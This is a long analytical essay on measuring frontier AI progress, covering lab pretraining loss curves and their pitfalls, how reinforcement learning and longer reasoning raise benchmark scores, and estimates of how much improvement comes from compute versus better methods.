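Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each lab uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Anthropic's losses are about a third of OpenAI's, which therefore does not mean that its models are three times better at prediction. Repetitive code, for example, is easier to predict than a novel. O’Shei (2026) points out in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that the tokenizer matters too. Units alone could reverse the order of the two labs. If OpenAI's tokens average four characters, GPT-6.2 Astra's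 loss of 0.761 per token is 0.19 per character, which would be lower than Fable 5.2's 0.237 if Anthropic measures per character.

Percentage changes in prediction error can also mislead, because each text has its own minimum achievable error and nobody knows what it is. A fall from 0.30 to 0.24 removes half of the avoidable error if the minimum is 0.18, but only a fifth if the minimum is zero.

Anthropic's loss curve steepens in 2026, as 机器之心 notes, but how much depends on which models one counts. The loss fell by 0.063 in the 37 months from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, or 0.020 a year. It then fell by 0.025 in the seven months from Mythos Preview to the unreleased November model, or 0.043 a year. Released models account for only 0.013 of that later drop, about half.

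### A break in February 2026

OpenAI's curve bends much more clearly. Cotra and Denain fitted it with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss falls by 0.022 a year on the earlier line and by 0.156 a year on the later one, which is 7.1 times as steep. They left OpenAI's unreleased model out of the fit, so the bend does not depend on it.

The factor of seven is less certain than the bend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR gives a range of about four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted. The ratio is unstable because its denominator, the earlier slope, is small. A straight line from GPT-3.5 to o3 falls by 0.037 a year, which makes the later slope only about four times as steep. A line from GPT-4 to o3 is almost flat, which makes the ratio very large. The later slope is a better guide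 to what changed, but it is based on a handful of models released within nine months.

Release dates add to the uncertainty. If OpenAI finished two base models six months apart but released them two months apart, the curve between them would look three times too steep. Knowing when each pretraining run ended would remove this doubt. Cotra and Denain discuss what additional data would help with the interpretation.

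One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its research and its stock of chips kept growing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud's date matches the bend. gw estimates that the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 Astra came five or six months later, which left enough time for another large run of three to four months. OpenAI could have fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated ideas, and then scaled up in stages on hardware it already had. gw doesn't insist that this is what happened, but treats it as the default explanation unless there is a better one.

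The comparison with Anthropic supports this account. METR updated its analysis after the 4 December disclosure and found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling, which would have left Anthropic with less to catch up on. If the account is right, the steep slope is temporary and should ease during 2027. The slope would stay steep if there has been a lasting change in how fast labs improve their methods, for instance because AI systems now do some of the research, but nine months of data is too little to tell which explanation is right.

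Task performance shows no matching break in early 2026 on either the ECI or METR's own capabilities index, the MCI. The ECI had started rising faster much earlier, from about April 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links that acceleration to the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on RL. OpenAI's pretraining loss was nearly flat at the time.

On 5 December, three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed a reason for the mismatch. In both indices, models can write at length before answering, and some make better use of that text than others. Progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while pretraining loss stays the same. They think the balance between progress from pretraining and progress from this skill has shifted over time in OpenAI's models. According to Techkoll, METR reviews such notes less than its full reports,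 and they do not necessarily represent the organisation's view.

The idea is plausible, but if better pretraining also raises the indices, it requires a coincidence. The gains from longer answers must have slowed at about the time pretraining sped up, or the indices would have risen faster. Researchers could check this by giving old and new models the same limit on output tokens. If the idea is right, the scores of OpenAI's models on such a test should have accelerated in 2026.

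### Could the fall be an artefact of the test?

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how the company measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase describes this as doubtful but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out text.

A small sample makes the average noisy, though OpenAI has not given the figures needed to calculate by how much. As a rough estimate, suppose the error on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2 and the sample contains 100,000 tokens. The uncertainty in the average is then 2/√100,000, or about 0.006. Tokens in the same file resemble one another, so the sample might be worth only 10,000 independent tokens, which would raise the uncertainty to 0.02. That would be ten times the 0.002 difference between GPT-4o and o3, but too small to produce a fall of 0.115. Comparisons between models are more precise than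 this because every model is tested on the same easy and hard passages.

Even a sample large enough to give a precise average can be a poor guide to other text. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of 546 English and code domains because a single average hides how well a model fits each one. OpenAI's sample covers one company's code. If it is recent enough to include code written by OpenAI's models, later OpenAI models may also predict it unusually well.

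OpenAI also changed its tokenizer during this period. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, which has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o moved to o200k, which has about 200,000. A larger vocabulary contains longer tokens, which raises the loss per token. If OpenAI did not correct for this, its early figures are too low compared with the later ones. If the new tokens are 5% longer on this code, GPT-3.5's loss would be 1.04 on the new scale, and the line from GPT-3.5 to o3 would fall by 0.058 a year instead of 0.037. The slope since February 2026 would still be almost three times as steep. The switch also happened in 2024, so it cannot have caused a bend two years later.

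Ord's more specific objection is that labs now put more emphasis on code in training, and the test consists of code. A model trained on more code and less of everything else will predict code better, even if its general ability has not changed. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mixture as one of the unglamorous choices that may bring future gains.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, offers a partial reply. The study covers 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 whose base models anyone can download. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended, and adjusted for differences between tokenizers. Losses on the three collections correlated strongly. Ivanov then fitted a formula that estimates a model's ECI score from its loss and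 release date, and the main results hardly changed with the type of text.

That is good evidence that loss on code usually reflects something general, but it is weaker evidence about OpenAI. The 19 models range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and a model a hundred times larger is likely to be better on any kind of text, so the difference in size alone produces a strong correlation. A single lab that gradually shifted its training data towards code could still show a misleading trend. OpenAI could resolve this by publishing the same models' losses on recent prose.

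Changes in the training objective are harder to correct for. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it gives the right token a probability of zero. A lab that starts training its models to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words, may change their loss in less obvious ways. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set for all the frontier labs. That would remove the differences in text and units between OpenAI and Anthropic, but not the differences in objective.

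These objections mainly raise doubts about how fast OpenAI's loss fell and how far the improvement extends beyond code. None of them makes it likely that the loss stopped falling.

### Dates on the axis instead of compute

Both labs plotted loss against date, so their charts show that pretraining has improved but not how much of the improvement came from extra compute. Loss can fall because of a larger run, better methods, or training text that is cleaner or closer to the test. The timing of the fall does not settle the argument of 2025 either. OpenAI's loss began to drop as large new data centres opened, which fits the view that labs had been short of hardware. But the timing also fits a backlog of research, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP each.

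The step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 is the closest thing to a measured return on compute, because OpenAI aimed to use ten times as much. The loss fell by about 0.034. Under the corrected scaling law, a tenfold increase in compute removes about 34% of the loss above the floor, which is the level that more compute alone can't get below. If the same rate applied to OpenAI's code, GPT-4's loss was 0.10 above the floor, and the floor for that recipe was 0.81, well above the loss of GPT-6.2 Astra.

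If the floor is much lower, say 0.50, the tenfold increase removed only 8% of the excess. At that rate, reaching GPT-6.2 Astra's loss would take more than 10,000 times GPT-4.5's compute, far more than any lab has. On either assumption, better methods or better data must have produced much of the improvement since 2025.

The argument is fragile, however, because it depends on a difference of 0.034 between two models with different tokenizers. If correcting for the tokenizers raised GPT-4's loss by 5%, the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 would be 0.080 and the implied floor would be 0.72. A larger run with much the same recipe could then have reached GPT-6.2 Astra's loss in principle, though it would still have needed enormous compute. GPT-4.5 also had better methods than GPT-4, so not all of its gain came from compute.

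Labs could answer the question with experiments they have probably already run. For each year's recipe, a lab would measure the losses of its ladder of small and medium-sized models on the same text. The slope along one ladder gives the return to compute with methods held constant, and the gap between one year's ladder and the next gives the effect of better methods and data. Publishing the ladders would take little extra compute, but competitors would learn a good deal about how efficient each lab has become.

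### The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70

A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki, using the curve, expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. At the lower end of that range, the typical probability assigned to the correct next token would exceed one half. According to overfeed.news, he also thinks another wave of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

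OpenAI's unreleased model has a loss of 0.732, which is 0.032 above the top of the range. At the 2026 pace, OpenAI would enter the range within months. If the loss fell unusually fast in 2026 because OpenAI was catching up, the average fall since GPT-4, 0.041 a year, is a better guide. At that rate, the loss would reach 0.70 about nine months after November 2026 and 0.68 about fifteen months after.

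The compute this would take depends on the floor, which Pachocki lists among the unknowns. The table assumes that methods stay the same and that each tenfold increase in compute removes 34% of the excess.

| Assumed floor | Excess at 0.732 | Excess at 0.70 | Extra compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.232 | 0.200 | 2.3 times |
| 0.60 | 0.132 | 0.100 | 4.7 times |
| 0.65 | 0.082 | 0.050 | 15 times |
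| 0.68 | 0.052 | 0.020 | 200 times |

If the floor is low, an ordinary increase in the size of the next run would be enough, but if it is near 0.68, even a very rich lab would first have to find better methods or data.

It is harder to tell whether anything special happens at 0.70. "Transformative" is vague enough that almost any impressive result in 2027 could count as a success. People also noticed the match between 0.76 and mathematics only afterwards. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The models that produced the mathematics had also gone through RL and could reason at length, so pretraining was not the only thing that had changed.

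A fair test would start with a list of tasks that the 0.732 model fails even after full later training. The list should be written and dated before any model reaches the range, and an outside group should hold it. Pachocki would state how many of the tasks he expects a model at 0.69 to complete.

OpenAI would then need base models at several losses, for example 0.73, 0.71 and 0.69. It could save copies at different points in one long pretraining run, finish each with a short cooldown of the learning rate, and give all of them the same RL and output token limit. A sharp rise in completed tasks as loss falls from 0.71 to 0.69 would support the forecast. A gradual rise across all the copies would mean that this range has no special importance. If the copy at 0.73 caught up after more RL, pretraining loss would not be what limited it.

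Waiting for the next model would not isolate the effect of lower loss. In Ivanov's sample, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year even among models with the same pretraining loss, so a model that reaches a loss of 0.69 late in 2027 would probably be better than today's for reasons unrelated to its loss.

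## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning: gains that prediction error does not show

OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but in that time its models went from answering immediately to working through hard problems step by step. Reinforcement learning (RL) and the longer reasoning that comes with it account for much of that change. Neither affects pretraining loss, which is measured before RL begins.

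### Learning from graded attempts

RL works most easily on tasks that a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that has to pass a set of tests. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical set-up. At each training step the model receives 48 problems and writes 16 attempts at each, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. A grader gives each attempt a score, here 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training program then works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the others on the same problem:

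advantage = score − average score of the 16 attempts

If four of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The program adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in right attempts more likely and those in wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. If only one attempt had been right, its advantage would have been 0.94, so a right attempt has a larger effect on the parameters when right attempts are rare.

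When all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Khatri and colleagues left such problems out of the calculation, and permanently stopped using any problem that the model solved at least 90% of the time. To keep training this way, a lab needs a supply of harder problems that its model can already solve occasionally.

Grades provide little information for the compute used to produce them. In this set-up, an attempt can run to about 14,000 tokens, and its one grade applies to all of them because the program can't identify which step made the answer right. A training step can therefore produce 11 million tokens but only 768 grades, whereas pretraining on 11 million tokens provides 11 million corrections.

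A model can learn to reason for longer without being told to. On hard problems, it tends to succeed more often when it writes out intermediate results, checks them and starts again after a mistake, so training makes these habits more common if the grader doesn't penalise length. The attempts can grow long enough to slow training and make it unstable, so Khatri and colleagues cut off overlong reasoning by inserting a sentence to say that the model's time is up.

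Training and inference compute therefore rise together. The lab has to generate long attempts during training, and the finished model writes long answers for customers. A stricter limit on length saves compute but makes the model less capable. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000, the model improved more slowly at first but ended up better.

### Same loss, different scores

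机器之心 reports that the figures Kaplan published for Anthropic in December 2026 include several models with almost the same pretraining loss but very different AECI scores. Losses are comparable only within a company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Reasons at length before answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | No |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | Yes |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | No |
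| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | No |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | Yes |

The score rose by 22 points in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss fell by 0.002. Epoch AI found that the best public score on the similar ECI rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models, and at that rate a 22-point gain would have taken more than three and a half years. GPT-4.5, a much larger model, scored only 10 points above GPT-4o. Kaplan concludes, as Faisal reports, that loss indicates the least a model can probably do but does not limit how much more it can do.

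Comparing o1 and o3 with GPT-4o is close to a natural experiment, but RL was not the only thing that changed. o1 and o3 also used far more inference compute per answer, so the comparison measures the combined effect of RL and inference compute. OpenAI taught o3 to search the web, run Python code and work with images while reasoning, which helps on some tests even if the model's reasoning is no better. The companies were also improving their training problems and graders.

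Comparing the Claude models helps a little in separating these causes. Claude 3.6 Sonnet scored 2.9 points higher than its predecessor without long reasoning, so better later training produced some of the gains by itself. The next step, which introduced long reasoning, added 7.6 points.

Anthropic tested its own models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's at publicly available settings. This makes comparisons between the two companies unreliable, but it affects comparisons between models from the same company less. On Epoch AI's public index, o1 scores 142.7 and o3 scores 147.1, a smaller gap than on Anthropic's version, though the 90% ranges of the two scores don't overlap.

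### The shape of the returns

When OpenAI (2025) announced o3, it reported that large-scale RL followed the same "more compute = better performance" trend as pretraining. It had increased both training compute and inference-time reasoning by another factor of ten and still saw clear gains. Outside experts found that o3 made 20% fewer major errors than o1 on difficult real-world tasks. OpenAI did not publish the amounts of compute, and because it increased both kinds at once, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

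Khatri and colleagues ran the most careful public study. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour), mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They set aside 1,000 problems and, after every 100 training steps, measured how often the model solved them. The results fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

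R is the share of attempts that succeed after RL compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, the success rate that the run would approach with unlimited compute. M is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B is the rate, which sets how steeply R climbs. Going from 20% to 80% of the total gain means multiplying the compute by 16 if B is 1, and by four if B is 2.

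The table compares an S-curve with a power law, using invented numbers. The S-curve starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours and a rate of 1. In the power law, the share of failures falls by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in compute. I chose that proportion so that the curves agree at 10,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Success rate, S-curve | Success rate, power law |
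|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23.6% | 17.5% |
| 10,000 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 100,000 | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 59.6% | 68.3% |
| 10,000,000 | 60.0% | 76.9% |

A lab with data only from the middle of this range could not tell the curves apart, but they support opposite decisions about the next run. Going from 100,000 to a million GPU-hours gains 3 points on the S-curve and 12 on the power law. The power law also fails at the low end, where it predicts performance below the model's starting level.

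Pretraining loss also has a limit, the floor in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, but a tenfold increase in compute closes only about a third of the remaining gap to it. Near the top of this S-curve, the same increase closes about nine tenths of the remaining gap to the ceiling, so an RL run of this kind improves quickly and then has little left to gain.

The ceiling depends on the method. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of their recipe by changing the numerical precision of the model's last layer. Some methods that looked better with little compute had lower ceilings, so small trials can mislead labs here as they can in pretraining. Other popular techniques mostly changed how fast the model reached its ceiling. The team combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and ran it for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run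 closely predicted the second half.

That forecast extends much less far than OpenAI's for GPT-4, which reached 10,000 times the compute of the small runs. Frontier RL also uses far more compute. The 200,000 chips that xAI used for Grok 4 would complete 100,000 GPU-hours in half an hour, though Khatri and colleagues had newer, faster chips. Their main curves measure performance on problems similar to the training problems, so they don't establish how far the skill carries over to other work, although scores on a separate mathematics competition rose with them.

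The ceiling also applies only to one model and one set of problems. A larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its RL compute and was on course for a much higher ceiling. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a since-updated survey, ranks model size as the most powerful of the options that Khatri and colleagues tested. A lab whose RL runs are levelling off therefore has a reason to pretrain a better base model.

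Khatri and colleagues found that it hardly mattered whether they used many problems with few attempts each or fewer problems with more attempts each, as long as the total number of attempts stayed the same. They left much larger totals to later work. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) examines how best to allocate sampling compute.

### Ord's case that RL scales poorly

Toby Ord published two essays on these gains in October 2025. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, he divided the improvement from a base model to a reasoning model into the part that appears when both write the same number of tokens, which he credits to RL, and the further improvement when the reasoning model writes more. Ord (2025) attributes 82%, 63% and 92% of the improvement on three benchmarks to longer answers.

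Ord's division is useful for working out costs but less useful for assigning causes. He accepts that a model without the RL training would not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens, so part of what he counts as inference scaling also depends on RL.

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* compares the returns to RL compute and inference compute. It uses two charts OpenAI published of o1's scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. In a later chart covering o1 and o3, the score rose from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, which is consistent with that estimate. Ord's rule of thumb is that ten times the RL compute gives roughly the same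 gain as three times the inference compute.

He also roughly compared RL with pretraining. Other researchers had estimated that using 100 times the pretraining compute, about the increase from one whole-numbered GPT model to the next, improves a model as much as using 1,000 times the inference compute. Since RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, matching that improvement would take a million times the RL compute.

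In Ord's view, RL had still improved models with little extra compute, because the amount used for RL started near zero. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for instance, used only 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. The table shows how the compute needed for a tenfold increase in RL depends on the starting point, with pretraining compute set at 1.

| RL compute before and after | Total training compute before and after | Increase in the total |
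|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.01 to 1.1 | 9% |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 2 | 82% |
| 1 to 10 | 2 to 11 | 450% |

xAI's presentation of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that its RL compute had already caught up with its pretraining compute. Ord thought the other leading labs were not far behind. He expected perhaps one more jump from a tenfold increase and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling", leaving longer answers as the main way to turn compute into better results.

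By Ord's rule, though, more RL can also make answers cheaper. If ten times the RL compute is worth three times the tokens, the new model can match the old one's results with a third of the tokens. OpenAI reported that o3 beat o1 at equal cost and speed, so at least some of the gain did not require spending more on longer answers. Whether the saving covers the extra training depends on how much customers use the model. In the table's first row, it does if answering customers without the extra training would have cost more than about 13% of the original training bill. In the last row, answering them would have to cost nearly seven times that bill.

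Ord's evidence is thin, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, so he had to infer the scale, and nearly all the direct evidence about RL comes from one company and one competition. The slopes also vary widely with the set-up. If success could range from zero to 100%, Ord's figure of a 10,000-fold increase in compute would correspond to a rate B of about 0.3 in the S-curve formula. Khatri and colleagues measured a rate of about 2 with their final recipe, and at that rate the same improvement would take only a fourfold increase. They tracked one small model on familiar problems, with a ceiling of 0.61, so their steeper curve doesn't refute Ord, but it suggests there is no single exchange rate between RL and inference.

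Epoch AI's other objection is that the added expense is temporary, because the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast. If long reasoning makes an answer 30 times as expensive, a threefold yearly fall in the cost of that level of performance would cancel the increase in about three years, and a tenfold yearly fall would cancel it in about a year and a half. This is a good reply for customers who are satisfied with last year's best results. But Ord's argument was mainly about customers who always want the strongest model, and they still pay for long reasoning.

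Results from later models contradict his broader conclusion that labs might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. OpenAI's loss curve shows that pretraining had not stalled permanently. Models also continued to improve in ways that pretraining loss does not capture. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored almost 5 points more on the AECI than Fable 5 with nearly the same loss, and Opus 5.5 outscored the company's unreleased August model despite a slightly higher loss.

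Those gains do not show that Ord was wrong about the returns to RL compute. If RL had already reached around 10^25 FLOP by late 2025, roughly what Ord believes OpenAI used for pretraining at the time, then the 2026 Claude models that stayed under 10^26 FLOP increased RL compute less than tenfold. By his rule, even a tenfold increase would improve performance only about as much as tripling the length of the answers. The rest of the improvement probably came from better methods, better base models and longer reasoning, but no lab has published the RL compute and answer lengths needed to work out how much each contributed.

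### A faster trend since 2024

If RL and long reasoning were a new source of gains, measures of finished work should have begun rising faster around the time these methods arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures for this acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted the following six months, then repeated this as they added newer AI models.

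The study found strong evidence that progress had sped up on every measure except WeirdML. The best fit was two straight lines, one for models without reasoning and one for reasoning models, with the second starting higher and rising two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves fit nearly as well on any single measure, so the study can't determine the exact rate. It also can't separate the effect of RL from those of longer answers and greater inference compute, because all three arrived within a few months of one another.

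WeirdML, where a single line fitted best, gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Labs have not targeted these conditions in their RL training. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers can be checked automatically. Progress may not have sped up in work that is harder to grade, and because the three measures test similar things, their agreement is weaker evidence of a speed-up than it seems. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change may not show up in its data.

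METR measures its time horizon in hours of human work, a unit that has meaning outside the benchmark. The size of an ECI point is arbitrary, so a claim that progress doubled in speed depends partly on how Epoch AI built the scale. Epoch AI dates a 40% acceleration in the time horizon to October 2024, the month after OpenAI released its first reasoning models. With that acceleration, a horizon that had doubled every seven months would double every five. The ECI's 90% acceleration appears to begin in April 2024, several months too early for the first reasoning models to have caused it, although dates estimated from so few models are uncertain.

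METR's time horizons are less reliable than their trend. METR treats the average time of the people who completed a task as its exact length and ignores those who failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis with more realistic uncertainty. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error as large as the differences between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of ten hours could be about four hours or 23. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that changes the length of every task by the same factor also changes every model's horizon by that factor. The doubling time would change if METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

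Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in METR's autumn update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the newest models are also becoming harder to measure. When a model's estimated time horizon is far longer than the longest tasks in the set, the estimate depends more on the fitted curve than on the model's measured performance.

People disagree about whether reasoning brought a one-off gain or a lasting increase in the rate of progress. If the gain had been a one-off, the best ECI score would have gone back to rising by 6 points a year after o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, reaching about 153 by September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, close to what 14 points a year would give. The faster trend therefore lasted at least two years, but RL may not have sustained it throughout. OpenAI's pretraining sped up in 2026, and better base models may have produced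 some of the gains from then on.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist thinks the industry-wide trend hides what happened at each company. In a late 2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the writer argues that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Each company's pace was steady before and after its speed-up. On this view, large-scale RL on reasoning caused Anthropic's acceleration, a year after it had the same effect at OpenAI.

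EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR sees the same break but favours a different cause. METR estimates that AI assistance with Anthropic's research probably drove much of the change, though it has no decisive evidence. nostalgebraist points out that nobody explained OpenAI's earlier acceleration that way, since coding agents were still too weak in 2024. However, Anthropic already had a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so nostalgebraist's account requires that the company did not scale up its RL enough to change the trend until late that year.

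If the cause is Anthropic's late start on large-scale RL, its scores should keep rising in 2027 at the new, steady rate until the gains from RL shrink. If the cause is AI assistance that grows with each model, scores should rise at an increasing rate. Anthropic's unreleased models gained 6 points from August to September 2026 and 4.5 over the next two months, which looks more like a steady or slowing rate, but three models are far too few to show which explanation is right.

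## How much of the improvement comes from compute

Since charts of progress over time mix the effects of compute and better methods, researchers try to separate the two with the idea of effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency

Efficiency compares a lab's current methods with those of some starting year. If the current methods need a third of the compute to reach the same result, their efficiency is 3, and a run of 10^25 FLOP is equivalent to a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP with the older methods.

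Suppose that in one year training compute grows fourfold and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows twelvefold. Because the two factors multiply, it is natural to divide the credit by counting doublings, or equivalently by comparing logarithms. A fourfold increase is 2 doublings and a threefold increase is 1.58, so compute accounts for 2 of the 3.58 doublings, or 56%. If efficiency had grown sixfold, it would have accounted for 2.58 doublings, and compute's share would have been 44%.

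Fourfold a year is a realistic figure for growth in compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate of 4.1-fold a year for notable models. Estimates of growth in efficiency vary much more.

### Estimates from past models

Most discussions start from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected the results of language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which parameters and training text became more effective each year. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (a 2.8-fold fall each year). Over the whole period, efficiency rose about 22,000-fold and training compute about ten-million-fold, so compute accounts for 62% of the combined growth on a log scale.

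Later models were usually bigger as well as better designed, so it is hard to separate the two effects with this method's statistical fit. Gundlach and colleagues note an argument by Parker Whitfill of MIT that correcting for this might reduce the estimated gain by about a factor of ten. The total gain would then be 2,200-fold instead of 22,000-fold, and efficiency would have grown only about 2.2-fold a year.

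Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way to measure the effect of compute separately. They placed 179 models on one capability scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI uses a rescaled version of this method for the ECI. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability extra compute adds, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that a developer trained with the same recipe, so that compute varied but methods did not. Only three of these model families had enough data, all from Meta and with four models each.

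The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same rise from compute alone, a lab would have had to multiply its compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, so efficiency grew about sixfold a year.

The estimate is very sensitive to k. A lower k means that compute adds less capability, so methods must have produced more of the observed progress. The LLaMA 2 family has a k of 0.20, which implies that efficiency grew fourfold a year, while the LLaMA 3.1 family has a k of 0.12, which implies 20-fold. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it. Their full range is from no gain to 50-fold.

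The same uncertainty appears when progress is measured in capability units. The leading models gained about 0.55 units a year, and better methods alone would have produced between 0.1 and 0.5 units of that gain. Compute's share could therefore be from about a tenth to four fifths. The sixfold figure is a reasonable central estimate, but we can't tell from it whether compute or methods contributed more.

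### Getting there first and catching up

Estimates are much higher when they measure how quickly the compute needed to repeat an existing result falls. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, Aaron Scher looked for the models that had reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far. He estimated that matching an existing level takes 16 to 60 times less compute each year.

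The main objection is that the first model to reach a given score is often trained inefficiently. Suppose it used 10^25 FLOP, when a well-tuned run using the methods available then would have needed only 3 × 10^24. A year later, another developer gets the same score with 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The compute needed appears to have fallen 20-fold, but a factor of 3.3 comes from waste in the first run and only a factor of 6 from better methods.

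Followers can also copy ideas that worked, or train a small model on a larger one's output without counting the larger one's compute. Ho and colleagues excluded models trained on such output from their estimate. The record for the least training compute also comes from attempts by dozens of developers, whereas only a few labs can afford to try for the highest score.

Even without copied models, the estimate depends on which models are followed. Ho and colleagues' central estimate rose from sixfold to ninefold when they followed the most efficient models of each period instead of the most capable. The table shows what each estimate would mean for a lab whose compute grows fourfold a year.

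| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|
| Models from 2012 to 2023 | 3 times | 56% |
| Most capable models, Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 44% |
| Most efficient models, Ho and colleagues | 9 times | 39% |
| Catching up, low estimate | 16 times | 33% |
| Catching up, high estimate | 60 times | 25% |

The last two rows are a poor guide to progress at the frontier, but they are more useful for estimating how soon a smaller company or a criminal group could train a model as good as today's best.

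### Better methods or a bigger budget?

If each leading lab had its own hidden techniques, a competitor could not catch up simply by buying chips. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tested whether labs have such techniques, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam in many subjects, from its training compute, release period and developer. They attributed any difference between the predicted and actual scores to the individual model.

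Ten times the compute multiplied a model's odds of answering correctly by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%. Methods shared across the industry made compute 7.5 times as effective between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. Measured between the midpoints of those periods, this gain is about 3.5 times a year, close to the older estimate.

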